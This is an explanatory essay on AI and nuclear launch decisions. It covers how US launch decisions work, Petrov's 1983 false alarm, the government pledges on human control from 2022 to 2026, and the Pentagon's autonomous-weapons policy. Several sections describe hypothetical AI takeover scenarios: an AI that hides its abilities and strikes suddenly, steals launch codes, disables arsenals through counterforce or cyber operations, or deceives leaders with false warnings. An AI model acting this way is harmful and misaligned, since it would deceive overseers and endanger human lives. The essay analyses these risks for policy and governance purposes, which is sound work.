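# Keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions and why gradual takeover stories rarely depend on it

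## How a nuclear launch decision is made, and what a gradual AI takeover means

Launch authority is the legal and practical power to order the use of nuclear weapons. In the United States, only the president has it. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces this arrangement to Harry Truman and the summer of 1945. As armed forces adopt artificial intelligence (AI), governments and researchers have worried that a machine might one day hold the same power. Nuclear delegation means giving an AI system launch authority, or letting it launch without a human order. Several governments have promised not to do this, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made the best-known promise in November 2024.

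Another body of writing concerns AI takeover, the possibility that AI systems come to control a society and people can no longer take control back. AI takeover and nuclear launch decisions can be separate issues, although films tend to join them by showing a machine that seizes the missiles and then rules. How separate they are depends on what a launch decision involves and on the kind of takeover.

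### The steps of a launch decision

Nuclear command and control is the people, sensors, procedures and communications that a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and transmit orders. It differs from country to country, and much of it is secret. The American version is unusually well documented. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that it consists of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space.

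Satellites with infrared sensors detect the heat of a large rocket engine almost at once. Ground stations pass the data to the North American air defence command in Colorado, to Strategic Command in Nebraska, which runs the US nuclear forces, and to a command centre in the Pentagon. Radars detect the missiles later, roughly ten minutes after launch. A missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine near the coast takes perhaps half that. AI could distinguish real launches from sunlight and sensor noise faster than a person can, but classifying heat signals would give it no control over whether US nuclear weapons are launched.

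**Warning and assessment.** Officers must then judge whether an attack is under way. The American procedure uses two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar, so that a fault in one is unlikely to appear in the other. AI could combine their data with other intelligence and attach a confidence level to the result. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, warns that such a system could report an attack where there is none or miss a real one. It adds that there have been very few nuclear crises from which a system could learn.

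It is hard to tell from outside how much AI is already used at this step. According to The News' *Nuclear disarmament era in reverse* (2026), which reports on the same institute's latest yearbook, analysts believe that AI in nuclear systems is used for support work such as maintenance and monitoring. American plans go further: the Pentagon's 2022 strategy for linking the sensors and commanders of all its services relies on AI to interpret incoming data, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that the strategy would also connect nuclear command to the network. Even so, a machine that assesses warnings has no launch authority and can only influence what the person with that authority believes.

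If the warning looks credible, the president joins an emergency conference with military and civilian advisers. The head of Strategic Command would probably explain the options, which are in a "black book" that a military aide keeps near the president. Jimmy Carter found the original war plans too dense to use in a hurry, and planners cut them down to a short list of options. Staff can also draft a new option during a crisis if it involves few weapons, though lawyers must still review it. AI could speed up that drafting and predict how an opponent would respond.

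Advice of this kind is not nuclear delegation, even if the leader follows it every time. A human would still be in the loop, meaning the machine could not act until a person approved. The obvious weakness is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. A leader with very little time has few ways to check the advice.

**Authorisation.** To give the order, the president reads out a code from a card nicknamed the biscuit. The code proves the president's identity but does not unlock the weapons. Neither the military nor Congress can overrule the decision, according to a separate Congressional Research Service briefing, although officers must refuse an illegal order. Some analysts estimate that a president who wanted to retaliate before the missiles landed would have less than ten minutes to decide. Policy does not require a decision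 that fast. Dumbacher, who worked on the 2024 US–China commitment while in government, notes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that a president may "ride out" an attack and retaliate later with the surviving forces.

Letting an AI system make this decision would be a plain case of nuclear delegation. AI Frontiers' commentary *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that no state would allow it, mostly for political reasons. Leaders rarely lack confidence in their own judgement, and authoritarian rulers are the least inclined to share power with anyone or anything. In China, the authority to launch rests with the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests from the Chinese military found none that concerned nuclear decisions.

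*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) is less confident. It cites the Soviet "dead hand", a system for sending launch orders if an enemy strike had killed the leadership, as a precedent for automation, and suggests that weaker states might find the idea attractive as they fall behind. The system is only a partial precedent, because by most accounts a few duty officers in a bunker still had to take the last step. But rulers who fear dying before they can order a launch still have a reason to want a machine that would order it for them.

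**Transmission.** The command centre turns the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters. The message contains the chosen plan, the launch time, and the codes that authenticate the order and unlock the weapons. This step can take a minute. AI could route the message around damaged links or look for tampering without making any choice about launching.

A machine that could compose a valid launch message unprompted would have the practical power to order a launch, whether or not it had the legal authority. Launch crews compare codes, and Knight-Boyle stresses that they have almost no context for judging whether an order is lawful.

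**Delivery.** Five crews of two officers share control of each squadron of 50 land-based missiles. Only two crews need to turn their keys, so the missiles would launch even if the other six officers refused. Land-based missiles can launch within two minutes of the order and submarine missiles within about 15, and neither can be recalled after launch.

Replacing the officers who hold the launch keys with software would be a borderline case. If the software fired only on an authenticated presidential order, a human would still have given the order, so the change would fall just outside nuclear delegation. But it would remove the "positive human actions in execution" that Congress, in its defence act for fiscal 2025, asked the military to preserve. Guidance software that steers a missile in flight has no part in the decision to fire it.

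### Petrov's false alarm

Human judgement made a difference at the assessment step in 1983. Shortly after midnight on 26 September, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the Soviet bunker south of Moscow that checked alarms from a new network of early-warning satellites. The computer reported five American missile launches, one after another, but Petrov judged the alarm false.

Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, reconstruct the probable cause of the alarm. The satellite on watch, a missile base in Montana and the sun happened to line up. High clouds over the base probably reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensor, where it looked like the glow of rocket exhaust.

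Petrov expected a real American attack to be massive and reasoned that nobody starts a war with just five missiles. He also distrusted the warning system, which the Soviet Union had rushed into service. The World Economic Forum's *How AI could increase the risk of nuclear war* reports that technicians told him over an intercom that they could not find the missiles on radar or through telescopes. This was an improvised version of the two-source check. His argument from the number of missiles, however, rested on an idea of how wars begin and not on any instrument reading.

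Accounts disagree about what Petrov did with the alarm. WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, The Man Who Saved the World, Dies at 77* (2017) reports that he withheld it from his superiors, against protocol. The World Economic Forum's account is that he telephoned a duty officer, who passed the words "false alarm" up the chain of command. Forden and colleagues think the warnings may have gone to the General Staff automatically.

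The popular claim that he personally averted a nuclear war is probably too strong. At least three levels of command stood above his, and Soviet plans at the time called for retaliation only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. He corrected a false belief early in the chain of command, from a post that had no power to launch anything.

Launch pledges don't protect the human judgement that mattered in 1983. Petrov never had launch authority, so a government could have an AI system validate every alarm in his place without breaking its pledge.

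### Gradual takeover and military power

In a gradual takeover, AI systems gain control over months or years, mostly through powers that people hand to them. A defence ministry might let AI run its supply chain and later its purchasing. Commanders might come to rely on it for planning, and companies might put it in charge of factories that build robots, some of them armed. Each transfer may look sensible at the time, and people could reverse most of the early ones. The takeover is complete when people can no longer take back control. Much of this could happen inside an army without involving nuclear weapons. According to AI Frontiers, support roles such as logistics and medicine make up over 90% of military jobs, and most military uses of AI are in support roles.

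In a sudden takeover, by contrast, an AI system that had hidden its abilities would strike within hours or days, perhaps by seizing an arsenal or releasing a pathogen, before anyone could organise a response. Nuclear weapons matter immediately in this scenario, because the AI would either attack with them or have to disable them before its victims used them. A gradual takeover gives people far more time to notice and object, but it may never include a day that looks like an attack. Even leaders with a working arsenal and full authority over it might never find a moment when firing would help.

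Either kind of takeover eventually has to deal with people who resist by force. Decisive military power is enough force that no opponent or coalition could resist successfully. Being ahead does not guarantee it. Between 1908 and 1912 Germany launched 17 large warships to Britain's 29, yet it fought the Royal Navy to a draw at Jutland in 1916. China deters the United States with about 600 nuclear warheads against 3,700. According to AI Frontiers, which gives both comparisons, policymakers seem to expect that, unlike in these cases, a modest lead in AI could become permanent. Nobody has yet shown that they are right, but the belief alone is enough to drive an arms race.

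Conventional forces are all military forces, including drones and robots, other than nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. An AI system that commanded enough of them might defeat every conventional army and still face states with nuclear weapons. Those states would rely on a second strike, which is nuclear retaliation with weapons that survived an enemy's first attack, such as those on submarines at sea.

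An attacker can respond to that with counterforce, which means attacking an opponent's nuclear weapons, launchers or command system to prevent their use. Counterforce does not require nuclear warheads. Su and colleagues point to Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons but used AI-guided drones in 2024 and 2025 to damage parts of Russia's nuclear force, namely early-warning radar sites and strategic bombers. The attacks came nowhere near disarming Russia.

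### Three ways a takeover could depend on nuclear weapons

An AI system might have to fire nuclear weapons to take over, because nothing else could cause the destruction it needed. A pledge to keep AI out of launch decisions rules this out only if keeping the pledge requires more than good faith from governments, since an AI system could steal launch codes from a government that never delegated anything to it. The fairest test gives the pledge its strongest reading, in which no AI system ever launches a nuclear weapon or orders a launch, whether by permission or by theft.

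An AI might have to threaten governments with nuclear weapons so that they gave way without a fight. The pledge also directly addresses this, since a system that cannot launch has little to threaten with. But it would not prevent a human leader with launch authority from making the threat on the system's advice or for its benefit, because a person would still be making the decision.

An AI might instead have to neutralise the nuclear weapons that people hold. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, describes how AI-based intelligence could make it much easier to find warheads, missiles and submarines, and how autonomous weapons could then disable the arsenal or its command system very quickly. Su and colleagues add attacks on the satellites that carry warnings and orders, and cyber operations against command systems before any launch. Deception might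 also work, if false assessments persuaded leaders not to launch. None of these methods needs launch authority, so a government could fully honour its pledge to keep AI out of launch decisions and still be vulnerable to all of them.

AI could also make nuclear war more likely without any takeover. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that escalation could grow out of automated systems, human decisions and incomplete information under pressure to respond, even if no AI system decides to start a conflict. A launch pledge may be worth having for that reason alone. Its value against a gradual takeover, however, depends on whether the takeover would still succeed if every launch pledge were kept.

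## What governments have promised about AI and nuclear launch

No treaty forbids a state from giving launch authority to a machine. Governments have instead addressed the issue in a sentence from a summit, a line in a diplomatic working paper, a section of an American defence act, and a UN resolution that no nuclear-armed state voted for. Some of these cover only the decision to fire, while others also cover the warnings a leader relies on or the officers who carry out the order.

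### The Lima statement

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. According to the White House readout, they affirmed that there was a need to keep "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This one sentence is the entire commitment. It doesn't mention AI and is linked to it only by appearing in a paragraph about AI risks. Affirming a need is weaker than promising an action, and neither government's readout defines human control.

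The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) has almost the same sentence, with "stressed" in place of "affirmed". Diplomats had evidently settled the wording beforehand, because the two accounts differ elsewhere. Biden objects to Chinese cyberattacks in the American account, while Xi's side dismisses the accusation as irrational in the Chinese one. Only the American account has both leaders urging prudence in military AI generally. Nuclear use was the only military matter involving AI that both governments described in nearly the same words.

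Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters in Lima that the United States and China had never made this statement before, according to the White House transcript. The United States had already made a broader promise with Britain and France in 2022, so the news was that China had now made one too, as The Public's Radio reported in *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). Earlier that autumn, China had declined to endorse a Seoul summit document on military AI that called for human control over nuclear use. When a reporter asked what had changed, Sullivan said only that the leaders had not had this agreement at their 2023 summit and now they did.

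The statement is an unsigned, unratified political commitment that binds the two governments only as long as their leaders choose to honour it. When Sullivan was asked whether Donald Trump, then president-elect, had given any assurance that he would keep it, he answered "No, obviously not." Trump and Xi later made their own statements about AI in September and November 2026.

The Lima sentence covers only the authorisation step of a launch decision. Either country could comply with it while letting software assess every warning and draft every strike option, as long as a person made the final decision.

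### The 2022 commitment by the United States, Britain and France

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) and commits its other members to forgo nuclear weapons. Its members review it roughly every five years. For the August 2022 review, the United States, Britain and France submitted a working paper on responsible nuclear practice. They promised to keep human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about nuclear use. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes these words but attributes them only to France and Britain.

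Biden held the same position until the end of his term. *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang, 2024) reports that when he issued a memorandum on AI and national security in October 2024, he restated that a human should always remain in the loop for both informing and executing a nuclear decision.

The words "informing" and "executing" make the 2022 pledge much broader than the one from Lima. They cover the people who judge warnings and brief the president, as well as the crews who receive the order and turn the keys. It is the only promise by nuclear-armed states that could have protected a post like Petrov's.

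The protection this promise would give depends on how governments interpret "critical" and "involvement". A government might decide that filtering sensor data is not a critical action. It might also count an officer who merely watches software validate an alarm as involved, though automation bias could keep that officer from overruling the software for years. The promise is a policy commitment to the treaty's other members, not a legal obligation, and any of the three governments could change its policy without asking the others.

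### What American law requires

In section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", as quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*. Congress named three safeguards: the working of the weapons, the validation of messages from commanders, and the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human actions.

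The section mostly concerns what happens after the president has decided. It protects the authentication of the order and the turning of the keys, on the assumption that a president gave the order. The Lima statement, by contrast, covers the decision but not its execution.

Encode, an advocacy group that helped to develop the provision, explains in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the policy still lets the military use AI in early warning and strategic communications. This need not contradict the 2022 pledge, since AI can help to assess a warning while people remain involved. But nothing in the provision would stop their involvement from shrinking.

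The section is also weaker than a ban, because Congress used the word "should". AGORA's catalogue of AI legislation has an entry for the act, *Servicemember Quality of Life Improvement and National Defense Authorization Act*, which gives a section title beginning "Sense of Congress". That phrase usually labels an opinion of the legislature rather than a command. AI Frontiers nevertheless lists the section among laws and agreements "prohibiting fully autonomous nuclear decisions".

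Some members of Congress have sought a real prohibition. An earlier House bill would have barred federal money for launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that lacked meaningful human control. AIP's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* lists 20 Democratic and five Republican co-sponsors, but the bill expired when that Congress ended. In March 2026 the Office of Senator Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) described a new bill that would forbid the Pentagon to use AI to launch or detonate nuclear weapons. There would be little need for this bill if section 1638 already prohibited such use.

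### The UN resolution and the states that opposed it

On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command and control, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. Mexico drafted the resolution. A UN press release lists the nine opponents: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so none of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it.

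In the resolution, which has no legal force, the Assembly demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The resolution covers more than the other texts do, because these systems include satellites and radars as well as the links that carry orders. The Assembly also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish doctrines affirming that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons".

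RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, describes the opponents' reasons in *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, and none is an argument for letting machines launch nuclear weapons. Russia called it premature to debate the matter in the General Assembly before the nuclear-weapon states had discussed it among themselves. The United States, Britain and France objected that the resolution did not reflect the potential benefits of AI for nuclear command, and China gave similar reasons for abstaining. Pakistan thought the resolution too narrow, because the dangers of combining AI with nuclear weapons extend beyond command systems, and complained that it ignored differences in how states run those systems and how much they disclose.

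France, the United Kingdom and the United States' *Explanation of vote* (2025), which France delivered for all three, opens by affirming that they share the goal of a world without nuclear weapons. Some states without nuclear weapons shared their complaint about the resolution's balance. In the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), Japan said it had abstained because the text needed to balance risks against opportunities. Switzerland voted in favour, but thought the drafters could have done more to show how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war, and noted that they had not addressed what human control specifically requires in the nuclear field. Egypt regretted that Mexico had given up much of its original ambition in order to win over the nuclear-armed states, without gaining their support.

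The vote helps show what these governments are willing to promise. Four of the nine had already affirmed human control in some form, but all four declined to support a text that extended it to whole command systems and included a request that they publish how they would maintain it.

### Perimeter and the states that have promised nothing

Russia has joined neither the 2022 commitment nor the Lima statement. It also inherited Perimeter, the "dead hand" system, the closest thing to automatic retaliation that any state has acknowledged having.

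The Soviet Union brought Perimeter into service in 1985. By most published accounts, it works in stages. The leadership switches it on during a crisis. Sensors then monitor the country for the shock, light and radiation of nuclear explosions, and the system checks its links to the General Staff. If it detects explosions and the links are down, it passes launch authority to a small duty crew in a deep bunker. The crew can fire command rockets, which carry radio transmitters instead of warheads and fly over the country broadcasting launch orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet planners reportedly considered a version without the crew and rejected it. In 2011 Sergei Karakayev, who commanded Russia's missile forces, told a newspaper that the system was still on duty. It is not publicly known whether Russia has since added AI to it.

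The Lima wording could be read to allow the version of Perimeter without a crew. A leader who switched it on would be deciding in advance to use nuclear weapons if certain conditions were met, so a government lawyer could argue that a human had controlled "the decision". In practice the machine would determine whether those conditions had been met and then launch with nobody left to stop it, which is nuclear delegation by any ordinary understanding. The 2022 wording would be much harder to get around, because no person would be involved in informing or executing the decision.

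North Korea's written policy goes furthest in the other direction. A law it passed in September 2022 provides for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers the command system. "Automatic" may mean only that officers have standing orders, since the law doesn't describe any machinery.

India, Pakistan and Israel took no part in the 2022 or 2024 statements either, and their UN votes are the clearest evidence of their positions. RSIS reports Pakistan's reasons but not India's or Israel's. Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, so it could not easily publish a doctrine for launching them.

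### Uses of AI that the pledges leave alone

In February 2026, more than 60 specialists met in Washington to discuss AI and nuclear risk. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that they sorted the uses of AI in nuclear forces into eight groups. In seven of these, AI could help with weapons research, monitoring and early warning, advice to leaders, war planning, communications, maintenance, and managing the forces, including training and supplies. The eighth, "force direction", covers control of the weapons themselves, and a fully automated launch is only its most extreme form.

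The Lima statement addresses only that extreme, not the rest of the list. Among the other items, the participants considered AI in weapons research comparatively harmless but saw potentially extreme risks in AI that supports decisions.

In the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), the association's director, Daryl Kimball, quotes the head of US Strategic Command as saying in March that AI and machine learning are "now integral" to the command's mission because they help it interpret vast streams of data.

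### Why nobody can check

None of these promises comes with inspections. Satellites can photograph missile silos and inspectors can count warheads, but a command system that waits for a person could use the same computers as one that doesn't and differ by a few lines of code. An inspector would need access to the systems that states guard most closely, because anyone who understood those systems could try to disable them. The General Assembly asked only that states report on their safeguards voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security".

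Section 1638 is a partial exception because Congress can call officers to testify in secret and can withhold funding, so someone outside the military can ask what the software does. That may reassure Americans, but China can't rely on it.

Even with access, an inspector would not know what to look for. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Kimball calls keeping a human in the loop necessary but insufficient, because governments have not agreed on definitions or on any way to hold each other to account. A president who approves a strike after reading a machine's summary for 30 seconds might meet one definition of human control but not another.

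### Why the promise costs leaders little

AI Frontiers argues that Biden and Xi found it easy to rule out letting AI launch nuclear weapons because it was "something they would never have considered anyway". Sullivan came close to conceding this in Lima, when he told reporters he saw no imminent risk of anyone giving AI control of them.

Besides leaders' confidence in their own judgement and their reluctance to share power, the commentary gives more practical reasons. An elected leader who proposed the change would face a public outcry, in a country where only 3% of people think we should trust information from AI almost all of the time. The armed forces would also gain little, because AI is most useful to them for repeatedly finding and striking moving targets over weeks of fighting, while nuclear plans mostly involve large targets chosen in advance. Nobody has data from a nuclear war to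 train a system on, or a reliable way to stop an enemy from fooling it with false inputs.

This explains well why leaders don't want to share launch authority in ordinary times, but it is less convincing about leaders who fear that the first enemy strike will kill them. In the late 1950s, Dwight Eisenhower authorised senior American commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from the president. The Soviet leadership built Perimeter out of a similar fear. Both arrangements gave the authority to people rather than machines, which partly supports AI Frontiers, but they also show that leaders will delegate it when the alternative is no retaliation.

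That fear could grow. AI Frontiers warns that manoeuvring hypersonic missiles could cut decision time from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. The Federation of American Scientists says AI might find weapons that states had counted on hiding, which would weaken their ability to retaliate. A state with missile submarines at sea can wait out an attack, so it gives up little by promising never to automate launch. A state with a small arsenal and a vulnerable capital gives up more, and North Korea, which fits that description best, hasn't made the promise.

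### What a cheap promise might still achieve

Sullivan defended the Lima statement by saying that "you need to start somewhere". He worried that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on anything in either field, and thought an easy agreement could lead to harder ones. He was careful not to predict that China would take a further step.

There is some evidence that governments use easy promises to press others for similar ones. In the preamble to the 2025 resolution, UN members cited the Lima statement and the French and British policy, and urged other states to make similar declarations. Four of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states opposed the resolution. RSIS takes this as a sign that even a non-binding text can create expectations, since those states would otherwise have had little reason to resist it. That seems plausible, although governments also vote against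 resolutions just because they dislike the wording or the forum.

A norm against AI launch might also give negotiators a basis for further agreements. Kimball wants the major nuclear-armed states to turn the norm into a formal commitment, ideally a binding one, and to hold technical talks on "firebreaks", automatic barriers that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. The Federation of American Scientists recommends a procedural firebreak, under which the military would have to retest and reauthorise a tool introduced for maintenance or monitoring before using it for more dangerous work. Both kinds of firebreak would restrict things that militaries actually want to do.

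Progress towards them has been slow. The 2026 treaty review ended in May without consensus, even though its chair had cut the draft to the most basic principles. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals, had expired in February. According to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), the 75 members of the treaty that bans nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states on 4 December to keep their weapons under human control, but all nine of those states had boycotted the conference.

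Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, judged in November that governments have found it relatively easy to disavow letting AI launch nuclear weapons but have not yet formally committed to renouncing it. Its researchers still think that AI and nuclear weapons together may offer better prospects for agreement than either subject alone. In response to the common objection that AI changes too fast for diplomacy, they point out that armed forces adopt new technology slowly, so an agreement could stay relevant for years. They also expect the military consequences of AI to depend more on how organisations use it than on what any single model can do.

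## What governments have promised about AI in conventional forces

Governments have promised less about AI in conventional military decisions than about AI in nuclear launch decisions, and their promises are vaguer. Armed forces make conventional military decisions every day, and AI already helps with many of them, whereas no leader has ordered a nuclear attack since 1945.

### The Shenzhen agreement of November 2026

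The newest promise is known mainly from a television interview. On 20 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had reached an agreement on military AI in Shenzhen the day before. He said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that SI ("super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI) should not be autonomous "for major military actions". He also described the promise in a third way, saying that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

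These versions differ a good deal. "Any military decisions" would include a single drone's choice of target, while "major military actions" presumably would not, though Bessent did not define "major". The third version covers only the start of an operation, so an AI system could run the whole campaign once a general had approved it. Being involved in a decision is also a weaker requirement than controlling it.

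The Chinese readouts do not confirm the agreement. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should guard against the security risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". There is no sign that Trump accepted this proposal, which does not mention armed forces. The fuller Chinese-language report by 杨 and 王 (2026), *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"), contains the same sentence. The only new agreement it records is to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "constructive strategic stability".

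Trump and Xi also agreed to a joint text with Vladimir Putin that day. In Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the three leaders reaffirm that nobody can win a nuclear war and promise talks on reducing nuclear risks, but do not mention AI.

Trump's account was vaguer than Bessent's. He told NBC that he and Xi favoured "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed the definition (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). He also warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation*, 2026). Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

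China may well have agreed to what Bessent described, since governments often leave things out of readouts. But the evidence for this agreement is weaker than for the 2024 Lima statement, which both governments published in nearly the same words. If a dispute arose over the Shenzhen agreement, China could say it never promised anything so specific.

Even in a signed text, a limit on "major" decisions would be easy to avoid when machines can make many small ones. One drone strike is minor by most standards, but ten thousand in a month could decide a war, even though there might be no single moment when anyone launched a major operation.

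### The September summit

The Shenzhen meeting came after a year of slow progress on AI. China raised the subject in general terms when Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, but CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reported in May 2026 that no talks had followed. Later that month, in Beijing, the two leaders agreed to start a dialogue between their governments, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), by Tsinghua University's CISS, a security research centre.

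The United States and China named their AI dialogue at the White House on 24 September and set November as the deadline for its next exchange. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American fact sheet, which announces a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits. The two countries also agreed to set up a communication channel for "SI incidents".

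In the Chinese readout, given in full in *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* ("Xi Jinping holds talks with US President Trump") by 李 and 颜 (2026), Xi says more broadly that people must keep control of AI technology and that the two countries should jointly prevent its misuse. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, reads this as echoing the Lima statement. It does so only partly, because the Lima statement named one decision that a human must make. Under Xi's principle, a government could claim to have AI "under human control" whatever it had delegated, as long as someone could in theory switch the system off.

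The White House says that the United States and China agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", but the Chinese readouts still use "artificial intelligence" when reporting Xi's remarks. If the two terms mean the same thing, the promises are unchanged. But researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, and a government that later adopted that meaning could argue that its promises had never covered ordinary targeting software.

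Lonergan classes the September measures as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and easier to contact, so that an accident is less likely to escalate. Her main point is that they are not arms control. They would not slow either country's AI work or change the balance between them, and they include no means of enforcement or verification.

Such measures can still be precise. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation, and of unidentified objects detected by their missile-warning systems. The AI channel has no comparable list of incidents so far. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other.

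A working channel between governments for reporting incidents could be valuable if an autonomous drone strayed across a border or an AI agent broke into a foreign military network. It would do much less against a gradual takeover, because a defence ministry that hands its purchasing or planning to an AI system does so deliberately and has no incident to report.

Some researchers outside government want the United States and China to go further. CNAS urged Trump to reaffirm human control over nuclear weapons first and then move the discussion of AI in nuclear operations to working-level experts. *Advancing human control of military AI*, published in September 2026 by Brookings, another Washington think tank, pairs an American and a Chinese perspective on steps the two countries could take over acceptable uses of AI in national security, a wider subject than launch decisions or autonomous weapons.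 Brookings has run unofficial talks on that subject with Tsinghua University since October 2019, and members of both delegations wrote an earlier set of proposals, Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*.

### American policy on autonomous weapons

The most detailed official rule on AI and conventional weapons is an internal Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A drone that searches an area and attacks whatever tank it finds would therefore be autonomous, but a missile that steers itself to a tank chosen by a soldier is not.

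The directive requires designers to build these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does. American officials have explained that the appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation, and that judgement need not mean manual control. A commander who decides where and when to release a swarm of drones may have exercised enough judgement, even if nobody approves the individual targets.

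The directive adds a requirement that senior Pentagon officials review most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them. They check, among other things, that the weapon works as intended against an adversary who is trying to fool it, and that operators can understand what it is doing. Some weapons are exempt, including defences that shoot down incoming missiles under an operator's supervision. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

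The United States can therefore build and use fully autonomous weapons under its own policy. Taken literally, Bessent's broadest wording, which has humans involved in *any* military decision that AI makes, would forbid weapons that the directive permits. But the two governments would probably count the person who activates the weapon as involved, so they wouldn't have to change anything.

The directive also applies only to weapons, so software that plans a campaign or recommends targets to an officer falls largely outside it. It expressly excludes unarmed vehicles, so it doesn't cover robot supply trucks or the machines that maintain a base. Because the directive is a policy, not a statute, the Pentagon can rewrite it, but must tell Congress when it does.

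*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) argues that existing frameworks for military AI do not distinguish weapons that use modern AI from older autonomous ones. A ship's gun that fires at anything approaching above a certain speed follows a rule an engineer can write down. But a drone with a trained neural network may behave unpredictably in surroundings unlike its training data, so passing a test in one place is poor evidence of how it will behave in another.

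### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Companies that supply AI to governments can also seek limits on how it is used. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and already worked with the Pentagon, sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions.

Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons on grounds of reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in February 2026 that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but that current AI systems were not reliable enough to run them. He also listed operational planning and intelligence analysis among the military uses the company supported, so Claude could have kept helping to plan campaigns even if the Pentagon had agreed to all of Anthropic's terms.

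Pentagon officials replied that they had no plans to take humans out of decisions to kill. They wanted the right to use the models for all lawful purposes, and objected to a private company deciding which of those to allow. Their argument is serious, because voters can remove a government but not a supplier, and no army wants to discover in wartime that a contractor disapproves of its operation. But "lawful" is a weak limit on autonomous weapons, because no American statute generally forbids them. The main limit is a directive that the Pentagon wrote and can change.

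OpenAI accepted a contract on terms close to these. It says the agreement rules out using its models to direct autonomous weapons independently wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The commitment therefore depends on what those rules require, and the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires only "appropriate" human judgement.

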